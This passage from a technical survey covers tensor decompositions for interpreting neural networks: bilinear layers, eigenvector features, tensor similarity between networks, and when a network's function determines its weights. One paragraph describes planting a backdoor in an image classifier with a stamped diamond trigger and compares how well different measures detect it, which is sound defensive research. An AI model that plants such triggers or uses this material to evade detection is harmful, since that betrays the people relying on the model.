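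Harshman and Lundy's split-half test divides one mode, usually the inputs, into two halves and decomposes each separately. Real components should have matching vectors in the other two modes, while components that reflect noise should differ between the halves. Rare features can fail this test. If a feature occurs in only three inputs, there is a one in four chance that all three land in the same half. Passing the test isn't proof that a component is real, because if r is too small, for example, both fits may merge the same two features. A tensor made of a network's weights usually has no mode to split, since its entries are not a sample of anything.

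**Restarts.** Most fitting programs begin from random vectors and improve them step by step, so an analyst can run the program many times and compare the results. If r is too large, the extra components often differ from run to run. Disagreement can also mean that the program gets stuck in poor solutions although the best one is unique, so it helps to compare only the runs with the lowest error. Agreement has its own weakness. All the runs share the same model and the same data, so they can agree closely on components that noise has rotated by 20 degrees. In the example with δ = 0.01, the noisy tensor has exactly one two-component decomposition, and every successful run would return it. (For the stability of network decompositions across random seeds, see "Splitting the weight matrices of language models into rank-one parts".)

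## Bilinear layers, whose weights form an exact tensor

A bilinear layer's weights define a tensor exactly, so an analyst who decomposes it doesn't have to deal with noise, guess the number of components or choose the modes, as they would with measured data.

Bilinear layers are close relatives of the MLP layers in many current language models, which are *gated linear units*. Each hidden unit of a gated layer computes two linear functions of the input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

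y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let l_h and r_h be row h of L and R, and let d_h be column h of D. Hidden unit h computes the number (l_h · x)(r_h · x) and adds that multiple of d_h to the output. Written out in full, output i is

y_i = Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk x_j x_k, with T_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

The first mode of T indexes the output, and the other two both index the input. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the formula for T is a CP decomposition with one component per hidden unit. Training therefore produces a decomposition directly, and the designer chooses the number of components. If the layer also adds constants inside the brackets, appending a 1 to x brings them into the same formula.

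A typical layer of this kind, from a small language model described below, has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. Kruskal's condition covers at most 767 components at this size, but generic uniqueness extends to about 87,000, so the decomposition is probably unique. But the unique components are just the hidden units, which the analyst already has. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) states that MLP neurons tend to respond to diverse and seemingly unrelated contexts. This is why researchers look for other parts.

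### The symmetric part

The tensor T also contains information that has no effect on the function. Both input modes receive the same vector x, so T_ijk and T_ikj multiply the same product x_j x_k, and the output depends only on their sum. Replacing each slice with its *symmetric part*, the average of the slice and its transpose, therefore leaves every output unchanged.

Here are two layers that both compute x₁² − x₂²:

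```
one hidden unit            two hidden units
(x1 + x2)(x1 - x2)         x1·x1 - x2·x2

   [ 1 -1 ]                   [ 1  0 ]
   [ 1 -1 ]                   [ 0 -1 ]
```

The slices differ, and the tensors have CP ranks 1 and 2, but both slices have the same symmetric part, the matrix on the right. A CP decomposition of T can therefore be unique and still depend on details of the weights that never affect the output.

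To learn about the function, the analyst has to decompose the symmetrised tensor

S_ijk = ½ Σ_h D_ih (L_hj R_hk + R_hj L_hk)

In S, hidden unit h contributes the outer product of d_h and the matrix ½(l_h r_hᵀ + r_h l_hᵀ). This matrix has eigenvalues ½(l_h · r_h ± |l_h||r_h|), so it has rank two unless l_h and r_h are parallel. A hidden unit is then no longer a single component. It takes two components that are symmetric in the input modes to build it, because a product is a difference of two squares:

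(l · x)(r · x) = ¼((l + r) · x)² − ¼((l − r) · x)²

These two components are not unique. Doubling l and halving r leaves the product unchanged but gives a different pair of squares, and other scalings give other pairs.

Block terms fit this layer better than CP components do, since each hidden unit is a vector times a rank-two matrix. If the blocks are unique, so are the two linear functions inside each unit, up to order and scale, because a quadratic polynomial factors into linear functions in at most one way. The hard part is showing that the blocks are unique. The simplest condition requires all the vectors l_h and r_h to be linearly independent, which allows 256 hidden units when there are 512 inputs. The Kruskal-style condition that Domanov and De Lathauwer restate allows 510. The newer generic bounds they tabulate allow at most 512 for a tensor of this shape, and they don't apply directly,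 because symmetric matrices have measure zero among the matrices those bounds cover. The layer has 2,048 hidden units, four times the largest of these limits.

The hidden units may still be uniquely determined. Together they have about 3.1 million free parameters, while the symmetrised tensor has about 67 million independent entries, so a parameter count does not rule out uniqueness. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) studies this question for networks of this general kind (see "Recovering a network's weights from its function").

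### Eigenvectors as features

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for parts other than the hidden units. They start by choosing a direction u in the output space, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. Weighting the slices of S by the entries of u and adding them gives a symmetric matrix Q, and the layer's output in the direction u is xᵀQx. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, so

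xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

Pearce and colleagues interpret each eigenvector as a feature. A feature with a positive eigenvalue counts as evidence for the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue counts against it. Because the input's projection onto each eigenvector is squared, an input and its negative have the same effect. Keeping only the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude, with their eigenvectors, gives the best rank-k approximation to Q. The calculation uses only the weights, although the analyst has to choose u.

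They first tried this on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. In a model trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues matched the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the lower curve. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by about 0.01%. The models had few large eigenvalues partly because they were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

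The top eigenvectors from separate training runs agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on model size. But such agreement doesn't show that these are the right parts, as Harshman argued about rotated factors.

A better test uses a network whose computation is known. Stephen Casper had set a public challenge to work out how an image classifier assigned its labels. The classifier labeled an image "true" when it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden picture. The method succeeded, but this was an easy case. The square of a single linear function of the image is almost enough to solve the task, so requiring the eigenvectors to be perpendicular distorts the result very little.

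### Results in language models

In language models the useful output directions are less obvious, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. They trained their smallest model, which had 6 layers and about 33 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It computes a "not good" feature, which becomes active after words such as "not" and "never" when the context has a negative sentiment, and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. The matrix Q for this feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the feature was active, its strength had a correlation of 0.66 with the value computed from their two eigenvectors alone, and this rose to 0.76 at large activations.

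They also tested many features at once, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's strength. Using two eigenvectors raised the correlation above 0.75 for most features. That is surprisingly good for a matrix with hundreds of eigenvalues, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

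The result also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Whether Q has low rank therefore depends partly on the output direction that the autoencoder supplied, and not only on the layer.

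### Why the eigenvectors are not CP factors

Choosing one output direction turns the tensor into a matrix Q, so the factors are again ambiguous. There are infinitely many ways to write Q as a weighted sum of squares. The eigendecomposition gives the one with perpendicular directions, even if the network's own directions are not perpendicular.

A small layer with two outputs shows the effect:

```
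y1 = x1² +  (x1 + x2)²        Q1 = [ 2 1 ]
                                   [ 1 1 ]

y2 = x1² + 2(x1 + x2)²        Q2 = [ 3 2 ]
                                   [ 2 2 ]
```

Each hidden unit squares a linear function, and the two units' directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), lie at 0° and 45°. The top eigenvector of Q1 lies at 32° and that of Q2 at 38°. Neither eigenvector matches a true direction, and the two outputs appear to use different features although both use the same two.

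Looking at the outputs together solves the problem. Q2 multiplied by the inverse of Q1 is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), which also appeared in the first example of Jennrich's algorithm. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), as expected. *Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (Beorchia and Galuppi, 2021) recalls the classical theorem behind this, that a general pair of quadratic forms over the complex numbers has exactly one simultaneous diagonalisation. This means that there is one set of linear functions, as many as there are variables, such that both forms are weighted sums of their squares.

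The eigenvectors of the "not good" circuit may hide simpler parts. A single product (l · x)(r · x) with perpendicular l and r has eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and its eigenvectors are the sum and difference of l and r after both are scaled to equal length. The circuit's eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66 correspond to two nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of about −0.03. Pearce and colleagues compare the circuit to an AND gate because it needs both a negation and a negative sentiment. They found that a sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. The natural parts of the rank-two approximation would then be its two linear factors, probably one for negation and one for sentiment, and those are unique up to order and scale.

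Eigenvectors for different outputs can also overlap. This was a problem for Pearce and colleagues, who wanted to build patterns that would make the MNIST model misread any image as a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector for that digit could also activate eigenvectors for other digits, so they used a pseudoinverse to find patterns that activated one eigenvector at a time.

Together, the eigenvectors for a full set of output directions reproduce the symmetrised tensor exactly. For the layer with 512 inputs and outputs, this takes up to 262,144 components, whereas the hidden units need only 4,096 (two per unit). The uniqueness theorems do not cover decompositions so much longer than necessary. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. They expect the orthogonality constraint to cause more problems when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest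 sparse dictionary learning on the tensor as a way to drop it.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) suggests a similar limit for a related method, which uses autoencoders to break a language model's activations into quadratic functions. The autoencoders recover a stable input subspace, but the individual pieces vary. This resembles the guarantee of a Tucker decomposition.

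### Comparing functions without choosing components

Some questions about a network don't require splitting it into parts. An analyst may want to know whether two networks compute the same function, or whether further training has changed one. For this purpose, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define *tensor similarity*, a version of cosine similarity for networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication:

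sim(A, B) = ⟨A | M | B⟩ / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M)

A and B are the two weight tensors, and M determines how their entries are compared. The simplest M symmetrises both tensors in the input modes, then multiplies matching entries and sums the products. Dividing by the tensors' norms, computed with the same M, keeps the value between −1 and 1.

For a single layer, the similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. This is because a cosine equals 1 only for vectors that point in the same direction, and a symmetrised tensor and its polynomial determine each other. In the earlier example of x₁² − x₂², symmetrising the tensors raises their cosine from 0.71 to 1.

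In practice Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer an M for which ⟨A | M | B⟩ is the average inner product of the two networks' outputs over random Gaussian inputs. For bilinear layers without constants, if P_i and Q_i are the symmetric matrices for output i, this average equals

Σ_i [ 2 tr(P_i Q_i) + tr(P_i) tr(Q_i) ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. No sampling is necessary. The analyst doesn't choose a rank, a set of components or an orthogonality constraint either, because every way of splitting up the same function gives the same number. The price is that the number reveals nothing about the parts, although the analyst can compute it separately for each output.

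For deeper networks, a similarity of 1 still implies proportional functions, but a lower similarity doesn't rule out proportional functions. The full tensors are too big to build, so the published algorithm works through the layers in order and symmetrises each one separately. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but their first-layer matrices have no non-zero entries in the same positions, so the algorithm gives a similarity of 0.

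In the first tests, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer model on photographs of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4. They added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9 and later put it back. When they compared only the outputs for digit 9, the model trained with the 9 removed resembled the models from before the 9 was introduced and was nearly orthogonal to those trained with it. The other measures they tried showed the change much less clearly.

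They then planted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them 9. The trained model classified 96% of stamped images as 9 and still had 81% accuracy on clean test images. The table scores how well each measure separated the versions saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

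| Measure | Images needed | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | None | 0.43 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | None | 0.24 |
| Cosine between the weight matrices | None | 0.15 |
| Similarity of outputs | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Similarity of outputs | Images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images stamped with the trigger worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't, but it needs a version of the model from before the attack, so an analyst who has only the finished network can't use it.

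Another test followed a one-layer model as it learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such models often memorise the training examples long before they find a general solution. Tensor similarity divided the run into three periods: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the model kept reorganising itself after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%.

The language test used a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It had no MLP layers, and its attention heads used a product of two linear attention patterns instead of softmax. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods of training, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. This result is harder to judge because nobody knows the true periods.

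Real inputs are not Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked nine input distributions on a toy task. Tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four inputs was always −10 and many of the weights had no influence on the answer. The guarantee applies only when tensor similarity is exactly 1. Two single-layer functions with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ, after rescaling, by about 14% of their typical size on Gaussian inputs, and could differ by much more on rare inputs.

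### Performance and the cost of switching

Bilinear layers outperformed standard MLPs in Noam Shazeer's 2020 language-model experiments and did almost as well as SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current models. Pearce and colleagues, who cite these experiments, also compared small transformers trained on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321 (lower is better). SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, which favours the simpler bilinear layer, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

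These transformers still use ordinary softmax attention, so each MLP layer is an exact tensor but the model as a whole is not. Making the whole model a tensor means replacing the attention too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that such transformers perform comparably to standard ones. They concede that if multiplicative models perform worse at scale, nobody will have an incentive to adopt them, though the models would still be useful as test cases. The bilinear models in both papers are far smaller than commercial language models.

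Most deployed models use other activation functions, so the exact tensor isn't available for them. Researchers have tried two workarounds. One is to convert a trained model. The nonlinear function in SwiGLU is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes linear when β is zero. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and gradually lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. Conversion therefore takes far less compute than training from scratch. But it produces a different network, so an analysis of the new weights describes the original only to the extent that the conversion preserved its computation.

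Belrose and Rigg approximate the network without changing it. For an MLP or gated layer with Gaussian inputs, they derive formulas for the quadratic function that comes closest to the layer's output on average. The function's coefficients form a tensor that an analyst can treat like that of a bilinear layer. For a small MNIST classifier, the quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. Linear approximations also identified directions the network relies on. Removing four of these directions from the input images reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%.

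The tensor is no longer exact, though. An approximation that explains 95% of the variance can still have an error of about 22% of the output's standard deviation, and this error affects any components much as noise would. The approximation also depends on which distribution of inputs the analyst assumes. Even for images of 784 pixels, Belrose and Rigg could not compute the best quadratic directly for realistic inputs, so they started from the formula for standard Gaussian inputs and improved the result by gradient descent. They consider polynomials of degree higher than two infeasible to compute analytically for large networks. Their method can do little to interpret a layer whose best quadratic approximation is poor. They leave applying the method to transformers to future work.

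## Recovering a network's weights from its function

Decomposing a bilinear layer starts from its weights, but how far the layer's function determines those weights is a separate question. Suppose two networks of the same shape give the same output for every input, but their hidden units respond to different things. An explanation based on one network's hidden units would then be no better than one based on the other's, just as the different accounts of the activation matrix were equally good at the start. A network is *identifiable* if every network of the same shape that computes the same function has the same weights, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the hidden units. Researchers have used uniqueness theorems for tensors to prove that some kinds of network are identifiable.

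### Networks with power activations

The simplest kind multiplies the input by a matrix W₁, raises every entry of the result to a fixed power, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, use a running example with widths (3, 2, 2), meaning three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The power is two. Here is one network of this shape, with the matrix of coefficients for each output:

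```
y1 = (x1 + x2)² + (x2 + x3)²      y2 = (x1 + x2)² - (x2 + x3)²

      [ 1  1  0 ]                       [ 1  1  0 ]
      [ 1  2  1 ]                       [ 1  0 -1 ]
      [ 0  1  1 ]                       [ 0 -1 -1 ]
```

Stacking the two matrices gives a 2 × 3 × 3 tensor with entries

T_ijk = Σ_h (W₂)_ih (W₁)_hj (W₁)_hk

This is a CP decomposition with one component per hidden unit. It is *partially symmetric* because the two input modes have the same factor matrix. The rank-two blocks of the previous section don't arise here, because a squared layer is a bilinear layer with L = R.

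Someone who knows only the coefficients can recover the hidden units. Let v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (0, 1, 1) be the rows of W₁. A weighted sum of the two slices, with weights f₁ and f₂, equals

(f₁ + f₂) vvᵀ + (f₁ − f₂) wwᵀ

The weighted sum of the two slices, with weights f₁ and f₂, has rank one only when f₁ = f₂ or f₁ = −f₂. Adding the slices gives 2vvᵀ and subtracting them gives 2wwᵀ, so no other pair of hidden units produces this function, up to order and scale. The same holds for every network of this shape in which W₂ is invertible and W₁ has rank two. The scale is not determined because doubling a row of W₁ and dividing the matching column of W₂ by four leaves the function unchanged.

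### How wide the hidden layer can be

With a power r, the tensor has order r + 1, and W₁ supplies the factor matrix in r of its modes. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs. Applying Kruskal's theorem to random weights gives Usevich and colleagues' sufficient condition, for at least two inputs and two hidden units:

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1)

Almost every network that satisfies it has a unique set of weights, up to order and scale.

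Take 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the width of the residual stream in some small language models. For squared activations, the condition requires 2d₁ − 768 to be at most 2 × 767, so it covers up to 1,151 hidden units. The usual hidden width is four times the stream's, or 3,072. The right-hand side is then 5,376/767, just over 7, so the network needs degree 8. (Degree 7 covers 3,068 hidden units.)

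A squared network with 3,072 hidden units fails the condition, but this doesn't show that its weights are ambiguous. Usevich and colleagues point out that stronger theorems on generic uniqueness improve the condition. For a squared network with d₀ inputs and at least as many outputs as hidden units, those theorems cover up to d₀(d₀ − 1)/2 hidden units (294,528 for 768 inputs). This limit is nearly the best possible, because with more than d₀(d₀ + 1)/2 hidden units (295,296 for 768 inputs), the squares of the hidden units must be linearly dependent, and uniqueness fails.

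A layer with only 768 outputs supplies less information, so the figure of 294,528 does not apply. Counting parameters gives an upper limit of 147,744 hidden units for such a layer. The network with 3,072 hidden units has about 4.7 million free parameters and 227 million independent coefficients, so its weights are probably unique, though the count doesn't prove it. Within Kruskal's range, polynomial-time algorithms can also compute the weights.

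### From two layers to many

Usevich and colleagues' *localisation theorem* extends these results to deep networks. It breaks the network into overlapping two-layer blocks, each made of two successive weight matrices and the activation between them. If one block is ambiguous by itself, so is the whole network, because other weights that compute the same function can replace the block's. The theorem gives a partial converse. The whole network is finitely identifiable if every block is finitely identifiable after its number of inputs is reduced to the smallest width from the network's input up to the block's input.

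The reduction matters after a bottleneck. In a network with widths (8, 3, 8, 8, 8), the last block receives eight numbers, all computed from three in an earlier layer. The theorem therefore treats the block as having three inputs, and the sufficient condition requires degree (16 − 8)/(3 − 1) = 4. With eight inputs, degree 2 would be enough. Borsoi and colleagues summarise the theorem as a plain equivalence between deep networks and their blocks, which leaves out this requirement.

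If the widths never increase and all are at least two, squared activations are enough for finite identifiability, except that a network with a single output needs degree 3 in its last activation. For any other sequence of widths of at least two, finite identifiability holds if each activation's degree is at least 2d − 1, where d is the width of its layer.

*Finite* identifiability means that almost every choice of weights has only finitely many rivals, after we discount order and scale. *Global* identifiability means that almost every choice has none. An analyst would want the second, because even one rival could describe the network in terms of different features. Usevich and colleagues give an example of two rivals:

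```
outputs:  (x1² + x2²)²   and   (x1² - x2²)²

network A   layer 1 squares   x1          and  x2
            layer 2 squares   x1² + x2²   and  x1² - x2²

network B   layer 1 squares   x1 + x2     and  x1 - x2
            layer 2 squares   x1² + x2²   and  2·x1·x2
```

Network B obtains the second output by subtracting its second square from its first. Both networks have widths (2, 2, 2, 2), and each of their two-layer blocks is unique by itself. Yet A's first layer responds to the two inputs separately, while B's responds to their sum and difference.

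Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exceptional, so that the networks their theorem covers are globally identifiable. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, prove this for networks with at least two outputs when each degree is at least twice the layer's width minus one. This bound requires a degree of at least 6,143 at width 3,072 and at least 3 at width 2, so the squared example falls just outside their theorem.

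### Trained weights are not a random draw

All these results are generic, so a trained network could be an exception. Some theorems avoid this problem by covering every network without redundant units. For two layers and a power activation, uniqueness holds if no two hidden units have proportional input weights, every hidden unit has at least one non-zero input weight and one non-zero output weight, and the degree is at least 2d₁ − 1. An analyst can check these conditions directly. For deep networks, *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) proves a similar result when the degree exceeds 4D(D − 1), where D is the largest hidden width.

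Power activations are a special case of polynomial activations. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies generic polynomials without a constant term. With these activations, hidden units can't be rescaled without changing the function, so only their order is undetermined. For two-layer networks with activations of degree at least 7d₁², the paper proves that the weights are unique, up to order, exactly when no hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another. For deeper networks, the proof relies on an unproved conjecture unless the degrees grow from layer to layer, each hidden layer has a single unit, or the activation belongs to a special family such as (z + 1)^r − 1.

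Covering individual networks takes a much higher degree. The table gives sufficient degrees for networks with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs.

| Activation | Weights covered | Sufficient degree |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Almost all | 8 |
| Power | All without redundant hidden units | 6,143 |
| Generic polynomial | All without redundant hidden units | 66,060,288 |

An activation of degree 6,143 is impractical. For realistic degrees, an analyst can use the generic result or, for a two-layer network, check whether the trained weights meet the conditions in "When a CP decomposition is unique".

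Residual connections can make the problem much easier. In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) study networks of constant width in which each layer adds its output to its input. They show that with a generic polynomial activation of degree 5 or more, the function uniquely determines the weights for almost every choice of weights, at any depth and width. Even the order of the units is fixed, because unit i of each layer adds its value to coordinate i of the running total. They prove this by comparing the highest-degree terms of the output, which determine the last layer, then removing that layer and repeating the argument.

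Unlike the networks the theorem covers, a transformer's MLP has a second weight matrix between the neurons and the residual stream. Reordering the neurons and that matrix's columns together leaves the function unchanged, so the theorem doesn't apply to transformers as it stands.

### Tensors made of derivatives

Many activation functions are not polynomials, but an analyst can differentiate the smooth ones. Take a two-layer network with a single output:

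f(x) = Σ_h c_h σ(w_h · x + b_h)

Its third derivatives with respect to the input form a tensor,

∇³f(x) = Σ_h c_h σ‴(w_h · x + b_h) w_h ∘ w_h ∘ w_h

The third derivatives of a network with one hidden layer, taken at an input x, form a tensor with one component per hidden unit. Each component is the "cube" of that unit's weight vector, multiplied by a number that depends on x. If the decomposition is unique, it gives the directions of all the weight vectors. With 768 inputs, Kruskal's condition covers up to 1,151 hidden units, as it does for a squared network with 768 outputs, whose tensor is the same size. The second derivatives at a single input form only a matrix, which wouldn't determine these directions because its factors can be rotated without changing it. The choice of x matters because a hidden unit drops out of the tensor wherever σ‴, the third derivative of its activation function,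 is zero.

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar used this structure in 2015 to train a two-layer network from examples, without access to its derivatives. They relied on a version of Stein's lemma, which converts an average of derivatives into an average of outputs:

E[f(x) S₃(x)] = E[∇³f(x)]

Here S₃ is the third-order *score function*, a tensor that depends only on the distribution of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, its entry ijk is x_i x_j x_k when the three indices differ, with small corrections when some coincide. As Borsoi and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

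1. Estimate the average on the left from the training examples.
2. Compute a CP decomposition of the result to find the weight vectors w_h.
3. Find the constants b_h with a Fourier transform, in which a shift of the function appears as a change of phase.
4. Find the output weights c_h by least squares.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples. This result was an early proof that an algorithm could learn such networks in polynomial time. It requires some conditions on the weights and a known input distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of natural text, but this is less of an obstacle for an interpretability researcher who has the network and can choose its inputs.

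Later methods use different tensors and assumptions. For the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the third-order average is zero if the inputs are standard Gaussian and the hidden units have no constants. One method for ReLU networks without constants uses averages of order up to four, and requires a symmetric input distribution and as many outputs as hidden units. Another handles a single output and non-zero constants, but requires Gaussian inputs.

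Evidence also suggests a limit on what any fast algorithm can learn this way. Borsoi and colleagues report that, for cubic activations, Gaussian inputs and random weights, the difficulty of learning is tied to that of decomposing a sum of random cubes. The suspected limit of about n^1.5 components therefore applies to hidden units too, where n is the number of inputs. For 768 inputs, that is about 21,000 hidden units, well above the usual width.

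### Using the slopes at many inputs

First derivatives are enough if the analyst evaluates them at many inputs. The *Jacobian* of a network at x is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a two-layer network, the Jacobian at input number n is

J_n = W₂ D_n W₁

where D_n is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each hidden unit's activation function at that input. Stacking the Jacobians gives a tensor whose slices have exactly the form A D_k Bᵀ that Harshman assumed. That assumption was doubtful for a feature's activations across token positions, but here the algebra guarantees it. The weights stay the same for every input, and only the slopes change. If all the sampled inputs lie where the activation functions are nearly straight, the slopes barely change, and the factors become ambiguous again.

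This method, known as *decoupling*, doesn't require the analyst to know the activation functions. The third factor matrix contains their slopes, and fitting a curve to each column gives the functions themselves, which may differ from unit to unit. However, the basic method relies on a unique CP decomposition, and *Making Tensor Decoupling More Robust and Less Parametric* (2026) concludes that it is unsuitable for noisy tensors.

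### Why a third layer breaks the CP form

With three weight matrices, the chain rule gives

J_n = W₃ G_n W₂ H_n W₁

where H_n and G_n are diagonal matrices with the slopes of the first and second hidden layers. Consider how unit j of the second hidden layer depends on the input. Its direction of greatest sensitivity is

Σ_i (W₂)_ji (H_n)_ii w_i

where w_i is row i of W₁. The slopes in H_n change with the input, so this direction changes too.

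The unit that computes (x₁² + x₂²)² in the rival networks above is an extreme case. Its gradient is 4(x₁² + x₂²) times the vector (x₁, x₂), so it points along (1, 0) at the input (1, 0) and along (0, 1) at the input (0, 1). No single rank-one component can describe this change in orientation, which Harshman distinguished from a change in length. The units of the first hidden layer keep their input directions, but their effect on the outputs changes direction because it passes through G_n.

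The formula for J_n is known as a *Paratuck-2* decomposition. It allows every unit in one hidden layer to interact with every unit in the other, much as a Tucker core does. The strength of the interaction between units j and i at input n is

(W₂)_ji (G_n)_jj (H_n)_ii

This core is a product of three matrices' entries, unlike a general Tucker core. Under suitable conditions, this structure makes all three weight matrices unique up to order and scale.

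Usevich (2023), in *An algebraic algorithm for the ParaTuck-2 decomposition*, gives a way to compute them with linear algebra. The method requires that neither hidden layer is wider than the side of the Jacobian it connects to, so it excludes the wide hidden layers of language models. It also needs many inputs. For hidden widths R and S, the number is

R(R + 1)/2 × S(S + 1)/2

This method needs 9 inputs when each hidden layer has two units, 3,025 when each has ten, and about 87 billion when each has 768. Other methods may need fewer inputs, but Usevich describes the usual alternating method as slow and prone to getting stuck in poor solutions.

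The slopes are not unique even when the weights are. At any one input, doubling all the slopes in the first hidden layer and halving all those in the second leaves the Jacobian unchanged. This scaling can differ at every input, so the recovered slopes no longer trace out the activation functions. De Jonghe, Usevich and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor-based Multi-layer Decoupling*, prevent this by requiring each unit's slopes to come from a single polynomial at all inputs. They also fit the network's outputs, in addition to its Jacobians. Their formulation extends to any number of layers, but the optimization problem is difficult, and they do not guarantee that their algorithms find the best solution.

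### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and its weights can't be recovered from them. But each hidden unit switches on or off along a boundary in the input space, and the function usually bends there. Rolnick and Kording showed how to reconstruct weights from these boundaries. As with power activations, the order of the units and a positive scale for each remain undetermined.

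Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and all hidden layers have at least two units, there is an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Earlier theorems required widths that never increase, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of weights that the function does not determine in this way. For each of these, infinitely many other weights compute the same function and differ by more than reordering and rescaling, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it.

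A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU layers of two units and two outputs, and that all the weights and constants of the second ReLU layer are positive. Outputs of the first layer are never negative, so the units of the second are always on, and that layer is just a matrix C plus constants. The output matrix W multiplies the result. For any M close to the identity,

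(WM⁻¹)(MC) = WC

so the analyst can replace C by MC and W by WM⁻¹, with a matching change to the constants. All the entries stay positive, and the function doesn't change. This is the ambiguity of matrix factors again, inside a nonlinear network. If W and C are invertible and the first layer's units respond to different directions, neither layer can lose a unit.

If one choice of weights in a polynomial network architecture passes the standard algebraic test for finite identifiability, almost all choices do. A ReLU architecture, by contrast, can have regions of positive volume where the weights are unique and others where they aren't, so a theorem about the architecture doesn't establish whether a trained network's weights are unique.

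Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function of a deep network with the smooth, S-shaped tanh activation determines both its architecture and its weights, up to the standard symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar report that researchers have only started to classify the symmetries of transformers.

### Weights and their meaning

Usevich and colleagues describe identifiability as critical for interpretability because it means that the function determines the network's hidden representations. An interpretability researcher usually has the weights already, so the theorems add the assurance that no other weights of the same shape compute the same function. This matters when someone claims that a network computes its answer in a particular way. For example, networks A and B have the same outputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can show whether the first layer separates x₁ from x₂.

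The uniqueness guarantee depends on the architecture. Adding one hidden unit to any layer of a network with power activations creates infinitely many equivalent networks. Usevich and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network with widths (2, 4, 4, 2) can be reduced to either (2, 3, 4, 2) or (2, 4, 3, 2), with each smaller network identifiable among networks of the same widths.

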